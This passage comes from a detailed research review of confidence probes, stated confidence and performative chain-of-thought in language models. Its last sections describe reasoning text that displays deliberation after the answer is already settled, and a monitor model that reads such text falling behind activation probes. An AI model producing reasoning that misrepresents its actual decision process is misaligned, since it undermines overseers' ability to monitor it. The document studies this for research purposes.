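On the full test sets, using the target model's own activations made little difference. In mathematics, the other models' probes did just as well. On factual questions, only Gemma's own probe had an advantage. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, which suggests that they are more informative in general, not that they contain special information about Gemma.

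However, the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They had the same result on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Suppose models A and B have the same result on 80 of 100 questions, and a probe on B's activations predicts perfectly whether B will succeed. Its predictions will also be correct for A on those 80 questions and wrong on the other 20, even though the probe has no information about A's internal state.

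Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but compared them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. In their main analysis, the target's own probe now did significantly better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but in none of the mathematics combinations. The table, from an extended analysis that added the larger Qwen3 32B, shows the difference in AUROC between the target's own probe and the best probe from another model, averaged over layers.

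| Target model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

All eight differences for factual disagreements in the table are statistically significant. The advantage was less consistent on Mintaka, where it was zero for Qwen3 32B.

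Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This is not a gain of five percentage points. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own probe covers:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}$$

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the gap, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the other model's probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. The same calculation for every factual disagreement in the table gives the models' own probes AUROCs of about 0.49 to 0.57. At the best layers, these probes reached roughly 0.53 to 0.61.

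So these probes predict little better than guessing once difficulty common to both models no longer helps, which is strong evidence that a question-only probe mostly reads shared difficulty. It doesn't show exactly how much, because questions that only one of two similar models gets right are often borderline for both and would be hard to predict anyway.

Selecting disagreements also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. To the extent that it detects B's success, as in the example, it now predicts the opposite of A's result. This can only happen if activations contain something specific to each model's success, so the result is still evidence of some private information about facts. But the gap overstates how much a model's own activations add in ordinary use, since they gave almost no benefit on the full test sets.

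The private information may be simpler than an estimate of success. The factual advantage first appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues think it reflects the model retrieving facts from memory. They also replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns. Probes on the models' activations for these sentences kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance on the factual datasets. Much of the signal therefore seems to be familiarity with the people and things in a question. A model could answer well because it has many associations with a name, without representing how likely it is to answer well.

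In mathematics, the names-and-nouns version kept 76% of the advantage on MATH, where terms such as "eigenvalue" indicate difficult topics. It was useless on GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems whose difficulty comes from the structure of the calculation. Any model that reads the problem has access to that structure, which may be why no model's own probe had an advantage. But these probes read only the question, and the study didn't test whether another model could read a finished solution and predict equally well whether it was correct.

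### Whether confidence guides behaviour

Even private information about success would not be a belief unless the model used it. Probes can read some quantities that seem to have little influence on the model's behavior. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* pushed one model's activations along the difficulty direction. The probe's readings at later layers changed, but the model reasoned for just as long. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that activations can contain the right option when the model chooses another. It trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the model's choice, and their predictions diverged. If the first probe predicts Glasgow but the model answers York, the information about Glasgow is not functioning as a belief for that question.

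The best evidence that models do use their confidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). In a four-phase experiment, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671B DeepSeek model and an 80B Qwen model 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

The models first had to choose one of the options. The researchers recorded each model's stated confidence and the rescaled token probability of its chosen option before giving it a chance to abstain.

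In the next phase, the prompt added a fifth option for declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its token probability from the previous phase predicted whether it would decline. An increase of 0.1 made declining about 12 percentage points less likely. The researchers measured each question's difficulty by GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options shuffled. Once they took token probability into account, difficulty added almost nothing to the prediction.

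This suggests that abstention depends on something more specific than how hard the question is. However, part of the relationship may come from how the model selects an option. It picks among the numbered options by their token probabilities, so if none of the four answers has a high probability, the fifth option, abstaining, can be chosen with a lower probability.

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma using the difference between its activations on two sets of 25 questions, all of which it had answered correctly. In one set it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and in the other the preference was weak. Steering toward low confidence raised abstention from 28.2% to as much as 66.5%, and steering toward high confidence reduced it to 7.0%.

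The vector clearly influences abstention, but it may partly encode the decision to abstain as well as confidence, because it contrasts confidence in an answer with confidence in abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect passed through a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift also includes the probability of the abstention option, which almost directly determines whether the model abstains.

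Finally, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold that ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose and less often when its earlier confidence was high. It was also far more cautious than its instructions required. A model with 80% confidence should answer at any threshold below 80%, but the researchers' fitted curve has GPT-4o abstaining half the time at a threshold of only 46%. The choices alone don't show whether its degree of belief was closer to 0.46, as a behaviourist could say, or whether it was 0.8 and the model was also strongly averse to errors, as a mentalist could say.

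The study also tested whether a correctness signal in Gemma's activations influenced abstention beyond the two confidence measures. A probe at the last token before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for token probability. The researchers then removed the part of the probe's signal that token probability and stated confidence could explain. The remainder predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, which is chance level. They conclude that the model relied on its confidence and had no privileged access to whether its answer was right.

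The correctness probe was weak and ranked answers no better than token probability did, so there was probably little extra information for the model to use. The result doesn't show whether a model would ignore a stronger signal, such as those that some probes find after the model has answered.

Stated confidence, by contrast, helped to predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for token probability, as in Kumaran's commit-or-abstain study. If a belief is something the model uses in its behaviour, stated confidence is a better measure of belief than a correctness probe.

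### A frozen probe after the user pushes back

Beliefs should also change only for good reasons. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be during a conversation, but a request to repeat an answer is not evidence that the answer is right.

Tran trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to 200 trivia questions and then froze the probe's weights. In one test, the user replied that the answer was wrong and suggested an incorrect alternative, and the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. The table shows how well four measures separated right answers from wrong ones before and after that reply, on questions the probe had not trained on.

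| Measure | AUROC before pushback | AUROC after pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Token probability | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Frozen probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

The probe went from one of the best measures to one of the worst. Its average score rose by 0.27 on answers that were wrong before and after the pushback, and fell by 0.35 when the model abandoned a correct one.

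The score rose on wrong answers even without pushback. When the user only asked the model to answer again, the score rose by an average of 0.32 on new questions that the model got wrong both times. It rose by the same amount when the user agreed with the wrong answer. A higher score would be reasonable after agreement, which could count as evidence, but a request to answer again gives the model no new evidence. Tran suggests that the frozen probe follows the answer the model keeps, whether or not it is true, which would make the probe closer to a measure of commitment.

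This result doesn't hold for most of the other models Tran tested. On new questions, the score for Llama 3 8B's repeated wrong answers rose by 0.20 after the user asked again. The rise for Qwen2-7B was too small to distinguish from zero, and the scores for Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B fell. The analysis was also exploratory, since neither of Tran's preregistered hypotheses held up.

The scores may have changed without any change in the model's belief. By the second turn, the conversation contains the model's earlier answer and the user's reply, so the activations differ from those the probe was trained on. On Qwen2.5-7B, the scores of probes trained on randomly shuffled labels barely rose, which rules out a shift that affects every direction equally. The added text could still shift activations along the correctness direction.

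P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones as well after the pushback as before, which suggests that the fault lies at least partly in the probe. The model could still tell right answers from wrong ones, but the frozen probe no longer extracted that information. A probe trained on first answers therefore needs testing on later turns before anyone uses it to monitor a conversation.

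## When the stated probability and the probe disagree

Probes trained on graded answers usually rank a model's answers better than its stated confidence does. One explanation is that the model has a good internal estimate of its chance of being right, but the number it writes doesn't reflect that estimate. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for this view in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, calling the poor calibration of stated confidence "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Their evidence comes from the geometry of the activations and from steering.

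### Two directions in the activations

Miao and Ungar tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on questions from MATH, MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They used three prompts to separate answering from rating confidence. An answer-only prompt asked the model to solve the problem. A confidence-only prompt asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how sure it was that it could solve the problem, but not to solve it. A joint prompt asked for the rating and then the solution.

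The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each prompt and fitted two linear probes. The accuracy probe used the answer-only prompt and predicted how often the model got the question right over 50 attempts. The confidence probe used the confidence-only prompt and predicted the number the model would state. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, which has had no instruction tuning, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance in its target on new questions, and the confidence probe explained up to 85%.

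To compare the two probes, Miao and Ungar took the cosine similarity of their weight vectors:

$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1\rVert\,\lVert w_2\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. The researchers conclude that the model probably represents how likely it is to be right separately from the confidence it will state, and they report the same pattern across all three models and all four datasets.

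A second comparison used differences between mean activations instead of probe weights. The confidence direction was the mean activation for questions with high stated confidence minus the mean for those with low stated confidence. The accuracy direction was the mean for questions the model usually got right minus the mean for those it usually got wrong. Under the confidence-only prompt, the cosine between these directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21. Under the joint prompt, it was negative and reached −0.63 at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this reversal the reasoning contamination effect because they think solving a problem interferes with judging confidence.

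The name doesn't fit the measurement, which used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The joint prompt even asked for the rating before the reasoning. At most, the model was preparing to reason. The two prompts also end differently. The confidence-only prompt stops at "Confidence:", so the next token is the rating, while the joint prompt ends with instructions on how to format the answer.

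The reversal may also describe the overconfidence without explaining it. If the joint prompt led the model to state higher confidence on problems it tended to get wrong, the high-confidence and low-accuracy groups would contain many of the same problems. The two directions would then be opposite whatever the mechanism.

### Why orthogonal probes can agree

The step from orthogonal weights to separate signals has a more general problem. A probe's output depends on its weights and on how the activations vary. If two probes read the same activations, whose covariance matrix is $\Sigma$, the correlation between their outputs is

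$$\text{corr} = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

This equals the cosine only if every coordinate varies by the same amount and independently of the others. Suppose that the activations have just two coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and that these correlate at 0.8. One probe reads only the first coordinate and the other only the second:

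$$w_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad w_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{corr} = \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{1 \times 1}} = 0.8$$

The outputs correlate at 0.8 even though the weight vectors are exactly orthogonal. Similarly, height and body weight are separate measurements, but you can make a fair guess at a person's body weight from their height.

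Two sets of weights can also have a high cosine when their outputs are uncorrelated. For example, the cosine between (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) is 100/101, or about 0.99, but the outputs are uncorrelated if the first input coordinate never changes and the other two are independent.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to tell true statements from false ones. A probe trained on definitions also worked on facts about the world, with an AUROC of 0.99, even though the cosine between the definition probe and the fact probe was near zero. Across all pairs of datasets, the plain cosine explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the formula with the covariance matrix explained 98%. The activations had 8,192 coordinates but varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Weights on the remaining directions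 hardly affect a probe's output but do affect the cosine, so probes with similar outputs can have a low cosine.

Probe weights also show only indirectly where right and wrong answers differ. Suppose one coordinate contains a signal plus noise and another contains only that noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, even though right and wrong answers differ only on the first. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared five probes trained on different subsets of the same questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the least similar pair of probes had a median cosine of 0.82, compared with 0.99 for differences between averages. The +0.26 is therefore a better guide than the 0.04 to how accuracy and stated confidence relate under the confidence-only prompt, and it indicates some overlap.

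The separate prompts make the 0.04 even harder to interpret. The correlation formula requires both probes to read the same activations, but Miao and Ungar fitted one under the answer-only prompt and the other under the confidence-only prompt. A model could represent a single estimate somewhat differently in the two contexts. One control would be to fit an accuracy probe under each prompt and measure the cosine between the two. If it were also close to zero, the original result would be little evidence of how accuracy and confidence are related.

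Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection. In a further analysis, they used matched activations to find ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence. Removing the accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explained variance, which they consider their strongest evidence. But this test has the same weakness as the cosine. In the two-coordinate example, deleting the first coordinate doesn't change the second probe's output, despite the correlation of 0.8.

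Two of their other tests do take the covariance into account. In the first, the highest correlation between any combination of directions from one set and any combination from the other was 0.40, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. In the second, they used the directions for one quantity to predict the other and explained at most 5.6% of the variance. These results are good evidence that the two signals overlap only weakly in these models.

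However, we would expect weak overlap if stated confidence tracks accuracy poorly, because accurate predictions of two nearly unrelated quantities must also be nearly unrelated. The geometry therefore confirms the gap but doesn't show what causes it.

Kumaran found a similar pattern in Gemma 4 31B. The model abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, so correctness and abstention were related, yet the cosine between a probe for correctness and a probe for the model's later choice to submit or abstain was −0.01. He also compared the directions for stated confidence and token probability, which he computed as differences between averages. Their cosine was 0.35 to 0.48 in the layers that best predicted abstention in Gemma 4, and about 0.80 at the best such layer in Gemma 3 27B. The degree of separation therefore differs even between two generations of one model family.

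The four-phase abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues measured explained variance instead of cosines. In Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in token probability. The activations added 27 percentage points to what token probability alone explained about stated confidence, and 45 points to what stated confidence alone explained about token probability. Kumaran and colleagues describe both measures as "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state. This is evidence for partly separate signals, though the internal state predicted correctness only weakly.

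### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar also tested whether the confidence direction affects the model's stated confidence. They asked each question with 11 versions of the confidence-only prompt, one of which told the model to assume it was probably wrong. For each question, they subtracted the average activations behind low ratings from those behind high ratings. They averaged these differences across questions to get a steering vector, which they added to the activations while the model wrote its rating. The table gives the mean stated confidence out of 100 at three steering strengths.

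| Model | Questions | Strength −0.75 | No steering | Strength +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 52.6 | 60.2 | 64.1 |

Vectors computed only from MATH worked on other datasets too. On MMLU, they moved Llama's confidence between 3.6 and 76.2, but Qwen's only between 58.3 and 68.8. Vectors from the base models also worked on the instruction-tuned versions.

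The direction clearly influences the stated number. But each comparison used the same question with different instructions, so the direction mostly captures how the model responds when told to be cautious or bold. By design, it leaves out differences between questions, which a useful confidence rating has to reflect.

The final experiment combined the steering vector with the accuracy probe to correct the stated confidence:

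1. The probe reads the question and estimates the model's chance of solving it. Isotonic regression on separate questions then recalibrates this estimate.
2. On those same separate questions, the researchers measure the average confidence that the model states at each steering strength.
3. For each new question, they choose the strength that should make the model state the probe's estimate, and average the stated confidence over 50 samples.

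On MATH, this reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These are 3.4-fold to 10.6-fold improvements, a wider range than the four- to seven-fold that Miao and Ungar state in their summary.

This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the model had failed to read out its own estimate. If the probe gives 0.3, the method pushes the model to write about 30. It would do the same with an estimate from a different model or a random number. The low ECE shows that the probe's estimates were good and that steering can control the stated number. Printing the probe's estimate directly should work about as well. Also, only the corrected number drew on graded questions, and Yang and colleagues showed that recalibration alone can remove much of such a gap.

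Steering along the accuracy direction would test more directly for a readout failure. If the model's estimate of its chances changed but its stated confidence stayed the same, the estimate would not be affecting what the model reports. When Miao and Ungar steered confidence under the joint prompt, the model's accuracy fell as they pushed the stated number further, which counts against the two signals being fully separate.

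### An audit with three question formats

In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues published an audit with hypotheses and pass rules fixed in advance. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of questions: popular and obscure facts from PopQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K, and easy and hard problems from MATH. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 500 questions.

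They first checked whether stated confidence is consistent across three ways of asking for it. One prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100, another asked for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a third offered a bet that scored one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. They had required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair, but the correlations were 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and bets, and 0.247 between labels and bets.

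Some of the disagreement arises because 13,121 of the 15,000 stated probabilities were 90 or higher, which left little variation for ranking the questions. But the models also declined to answer 26.8% of the questions to which they had given 90 or more. With a two-point penalty for wrong answers, a model should answer whenever its confidence exceeds 2/3. Either the stated probabilities did not express the models' confidence, or the models did not use that confidence to maximise their score.

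The negative correlation is particularly informative. Suppose that each format measured the same underlying confidence plus its own independent noise. Each correlation would then be the product of two terms, one for each format:

$$r_{AB} = \lambda_A\lambda_B, \quad r_{AC} = \lambda_A\lambda_C, \quad r_{BC} = \lambda_B\lambda_C, \qquad r_{AB}\,r_{AC}\,r_{BC} = (\lambda_A\lambda_B\lambda_C)^2 \ge 0$$

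Two of the three correlations in the audit are positive and one is negative, with a confidence interval of −0.111 to −0.030. If the formats were just noisy measurements of one quantity, the product of the three correlations would not be negative. This argument uses the pooled data, so differences between the five models, such as how readily each one passes, may have contributed to the result.

Ghosh and colleagues then compared stated confidence with a probe that read the end of the question. They sampled ten answers to each question, measured their semantic entropy, and trained the probe to predict whether that entropy was above or below the median for that model and question set. The probe therefore estimated how much the sampled answers agreed, not whether they were correct.

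Across all the test questions, stated confidence and the probe's score had a correlation of 0.086. After recalibration within each combination of model and question set, the correlation rose to 0.83. Neither figure is a good measure of how far the two agree on individual questions. The median split makes the probe's raw score relative to other questions in the same combination, so it can't show that one combination is harder than another. Recalibration makes both measures high for easy combinations and low for hard ones, and most of the 0.83 comes from those differences in difficulty.

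The fairest comparison uses the 842 test questions for which all three measures were available. The models answered 28% of them correctly. The scores below are for recalibrated measures.

| Measure | ECE | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe for sampling agreement | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
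| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence and the probe were almost equally well calibrated, but the probe was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Predicting the overall accuracy for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.202, so stated confidence did contain some information. Part of that information was about which model and question set an answer came from, because the recalibrated values stayed close to the average accuracy for each combination.

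The probe's advantage may not come from the model's computations either. Ghosh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in each question, giving more weight to rare words. In 12 of the 24 combinations with a valid probe, including nine of the 11 with factual questions, this classifier did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe became useful. The probe at its best layer beat the classifier in every combination, by 0.04 to 0.25 in AUROC, though choosing the best of 21 layers after the fact exaggerates the lead. The lead was largest on GSM8K, where it is hard to tell from a question's words how difficult the arithmetic is.

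Most of the hypotheses failed. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, the formats did not agree, and sampling agreement was not better calibrated than the probe and stated confidence. They also expected disagreements to fall into distinct groups that features of the question could predict, but this did not hold consistently across combinations. They could not compare the 7B base model with its instruction-tuned version because the base model used essentially only two of the five labels. The remaining hypothesis was partly supported. Probes became useful earlier in the network for factual questions (at about 7% of the depth) than for reasoning questions (about 28%), but they did not become useful earlier in larger models.

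### A probe that detects a mistake in the prompt

A probe and a stated confidence sometimes disagree about something more specific than the chance that the answer is right. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and secretly replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. The errors included adding instead of multiplying, using the wrong unit, and being off by one. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3 4B with and without its reasoning mode.

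A linear probe distinguished corrupted prompts from correct ones with an AUROC of at least 0.985 in every model, but the models' output gave almost no sign of the corruption. The ordinary models never hedged. When asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave the lowest or highest score on the scale, with similar error rates at both. Goel and colleagues conclude that the models encode the error but do not express it.

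The same probe did not help predict whether the error would make the final answer wrong. Among corrupted prompts, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, close to chance. In one experiment, the researchers had Qwen2.5 3B redo the corrupted step whenever the probe gave a high score. This corrected 21 of 65 final answers but made 16 others wrong. The model's confidence in its final answer could therefore be just as accurate without reflecting the probe's signal.

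The failure result rests on few failures, because a prompt counted as one only if the model solved the correct version, and the ordinary models solved only 23% to 31% of the correct versions. The probe had also learned to detect corruption, and a probe trained on failures might have predicted them better.

It is also doubtful that the models recognised the errors as errors. A corrupted prompt contains different numbers from a correct one. When Goel and colleagues averaged the vectors for all the tokens at layer 0, where each vector depends only on the token itself, a probe reached an AUROC of about 0.91. The model has done no arithmetic at that point, so a probe can detect most of the difference from the numbers and words alone. The probes did recognise kinds of error they had not trained on, with AUROCs of at least 0.916, so they were not relying on a separate cue for each kind. They could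 still have relied on a cue the kinds share, such as values that rarely occur in correct solutions.

### Four explanations of a gap

A gap between a probe's reading and a stated probability has at least four possible explanations, which can all apply at once. None of them is enough to make the stated probability dishonest.

The probe and the stated number may measure different things. Goel and colleagues' probe predicted whether the prompt contained an error, Ghosh and colleagues' probe predicted sampling agreement, and stated confidence may partly track commitment. Training the probe on correctness and giving it the same prompt as the model removes the most obvious mismatches. Kale did both, and the probe still ranked answers better than the stated number in all three domains, so mismatched labels and prompts can't be the whole explanation.

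Another possibility is that the model uses the scale poorly. Sarfati and colleagues found that their forecasting model's stated probabilities were too high above 0.5. Recalibration can reduce this fault, but it can't help a model that gives the same number every time. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL 2B, which answers questions about images, on pictures degraded in various ways. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, including one where its accuracy was 22%. An internal confidence score still separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.99. Cacioli describes the same problem in language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, where probes reached 0.6 to 0.8 on questions for which stated confidence was near chance.

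Asking for the model's confidence in a different format can show how much of the gap between the stated probability and the probe comes from the scale. In Tran's test of Qwen2.5-7B, before any pushback, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe did and much better than stated confidence did. The model's output probabilities already contained the information, so most of the gap arose when the model converted it into a stated number.

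The third explanation is that the model's confidence ratings are unstable across prompts. If a small change of wording reorders the ratings, those from any one prompt can't correlate strongly with a probe. Suppose two prompts measure the same confidence equally well, with independent noise, and their ratings correlate at $r$. Then neither set of ratings can correlate with anything else at more than $\sqrt{r}$. The audit's correlation between labels and bets was 0.247, which would put the ceiling at about 0.50. Averaging ratings over several prompts would raise the ceiling.

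The order of the ratings can be unstable even when their level is stable. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence in a group of small models was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. When the researchers rephrased the request, every model remained overconfident and four of the five shifted by less than 10 points. Better or repeated prompts might therefore improve the ranking without correcting the overconfidence.

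Miao and Ungar offer the last explanation, that the activations contain an estimate of correctness which doesn't affect the stated confidence. To establish this, researchers would need to rule out the other three explanations and then show that changing the estimate leaves the stated confidence unchanged. The evidence for stored confidence in Gemma 3 27B shows that at least some internal assessment does affect the stated confidence. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran's correctness probe did about as well as the model's stated confidence and token probability combined, so it found little about correctness that those outputs didn't already contain. But most of that information was in the token probability, with little in the stated confidence.

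## When the reasoning text and the probe disagree

A reasoning model can write paragraphs of apparent deliberation after its activations already show which answer it will give. *Reasoning Theater*, by researchers at Harvard University and the AI interpretability company Goodfire, calls this performative reasoning. The researchers tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and from the harder GPQA-Diamond.

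### Three predictions of one answer

The researchers cut each reasoning text off at many points and predicted the model's final answer from what came before. They did this in three ways:

- A probe with attention pooling read the activations up to that point and gave each option a probability. The researchers trained it on reasoning texts cut off at random points, with the model's own final answer as the label.
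- Forced answering closed the reasoning early, supplied the opening of the answer, and read the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D. It needs no training.
- A monitor model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw the question and the text so far. It named the option the model seemed to be heading for, or replied "N/A" if the text showed no preference.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor was much less accurate at first and then caught up. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. One MMLU question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave more than 90% to one option before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change.

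Doubt in the reasoning text doesn't necessarily conflict with a confident probe reading, because this probe measures how committed the model is to an answer, not whether the answer is correct. The mismatch is clearer when the text presents the choice of answer as still open, as R1's did.

To measure performativity, the researchers compared how fast the predictions improve. Let $A_{\text{probe}}(t)$ and $A_{\text{monitor}}(t)$ be the smoothed accuracies after a fraction $t$ of the reasoning. The measure is the average difference between their slopes, taken at every 5% of the text:

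$$\text{performativity} = \text{mean}_t\,\bigl|A'_{\text{probe}}(t) - A'_{\text{monitor}}(t)\bigr|$$

The second column of results replaces the probe with forced answering.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

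R1's reasoning was performative on the easier questions (MMLU) but barely so on the harder ones (GPQA-Diamond). The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, whose performativity score on GPQA-Diamond was still about half its score on MMLU. The probe was trained only on MMLU, so poor transfer could have lowered its early accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, but forced answering, which requires no training, showed the same pattern.

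Performativity is zero whenever the gap between the probe's accuracy and the monitor's stays constant, however large the gap is. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% while the monitor's rises from 40% to 100%. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.6, so performativity is 0.4. If the monitor's accuracy rose only to 60%, both slopes would be 0.2 and performativity would be 0, although the monitor could infer less from the text. The scores are therefore informative only alongside the accuracy curves. For R1 on GPQA-Diamond, those curves stay fairly close together.

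The monitor also had instructions not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" when in doubt, while the probe always guessed. A high score shows that R1's text has not yet revealed its answer, but on an easy question, a second model could often predict that answer by solving the question itself.

### Reconsiderations and the probe

R1 and GPT-OSS expressed second thoughts about half as often in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout as in other responses, which suggests that their deliberation is not only for show. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark each reasoning step where the model reversed itself, expressed a sudden realisation or questioned its earlier reasoning. For R1, it marked 2.0% of steps in the high-confidence responses and 4.5% in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

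The researchers conclude that these reconsiderations reflect genuine uncertainty. The rates show that the text carries some information about commitment, but the summary's claim that reconsiderations occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe is too strong, because high-confidence responses still contained them at about half the usual rate. Question difficulty could also explain the whole relationship, since a hard question tends to both lower the probe's confidence and prompt more second thoughts, even if neither affects the other.

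The researchers also checked whether a reconsideration appeared in the ten-step window after the probe's confidence in its leading answer jumped by 20% from one step to the next. On MMLU, 59% of GPT-OSS's windows after a jump contained a reconsideration, compared with 35% of its other windows, and R1 showed a similar difference. On GPQA-Diamond, R1 showed no such difference, and GPT-OSS's reconsiderations were less common after a jump. The results also changed substantially with window length and jump size. A reader can therefore treat frequent reconsiderations as a sign of uncertainty in a response, but can't use a particular "wait" to locate a shift in the model's confidence.

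### A settled answer or a leaning

When a probe can decode an answer early, the model's answer may already be fixed, or it may be provisional and still change. The probe may also be predicting an answer that the model has not yet computed, just as a person can predict what a calculator will display before it does the sum. Forced answering helps rule out this last possibility by showing that the model can already produce the answer.

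*Reasoning Theater* contains a clear example of a leaning. R1 had to give the output of a line of code in Python 3. After R1 had gone through each choice, the probe gave 90% to option B, which would be correct in Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions differ and changed its answer, and the probe's reading shifted to the new answer. A model can therefore still change its answer after a 90% reading.

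Early answers to easy questions are usually settled, though. In *Reasoning Theater*, the researchers stopped R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer. On MMLU, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the same threshold saved 33% of the tokens without reducing accuracy.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* located the transition more precisely by forcing an answer after every sentence. The probability of the model's answer typically jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. This happened after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, so the position depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. Before the jump, gpt-oss-20b often gave an answer other than its final one, with an average probability of 0.69. The text after the jump still had some influence. Altering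 half the numbers in it changed 28% of gpt-oss-20b's answers to olympiad problems.

Commitment can also be defined exactly. For yes-or-no questions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, compute the log-odds of the two answers at each token:

$$\delta_t = \log P_t(\text{yes}) - \log P_t(\text{no})$$

The model counts as committed from the first token where $\delta_t$ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of about 0.88), provided that $\delta_t$ doesn't switch sides between then and the answer. On simple arithmetic tasks, Qwen3-4B committed an average of 17 to 31 tokens before writing its answer. It also committed early to eight wrong answers.

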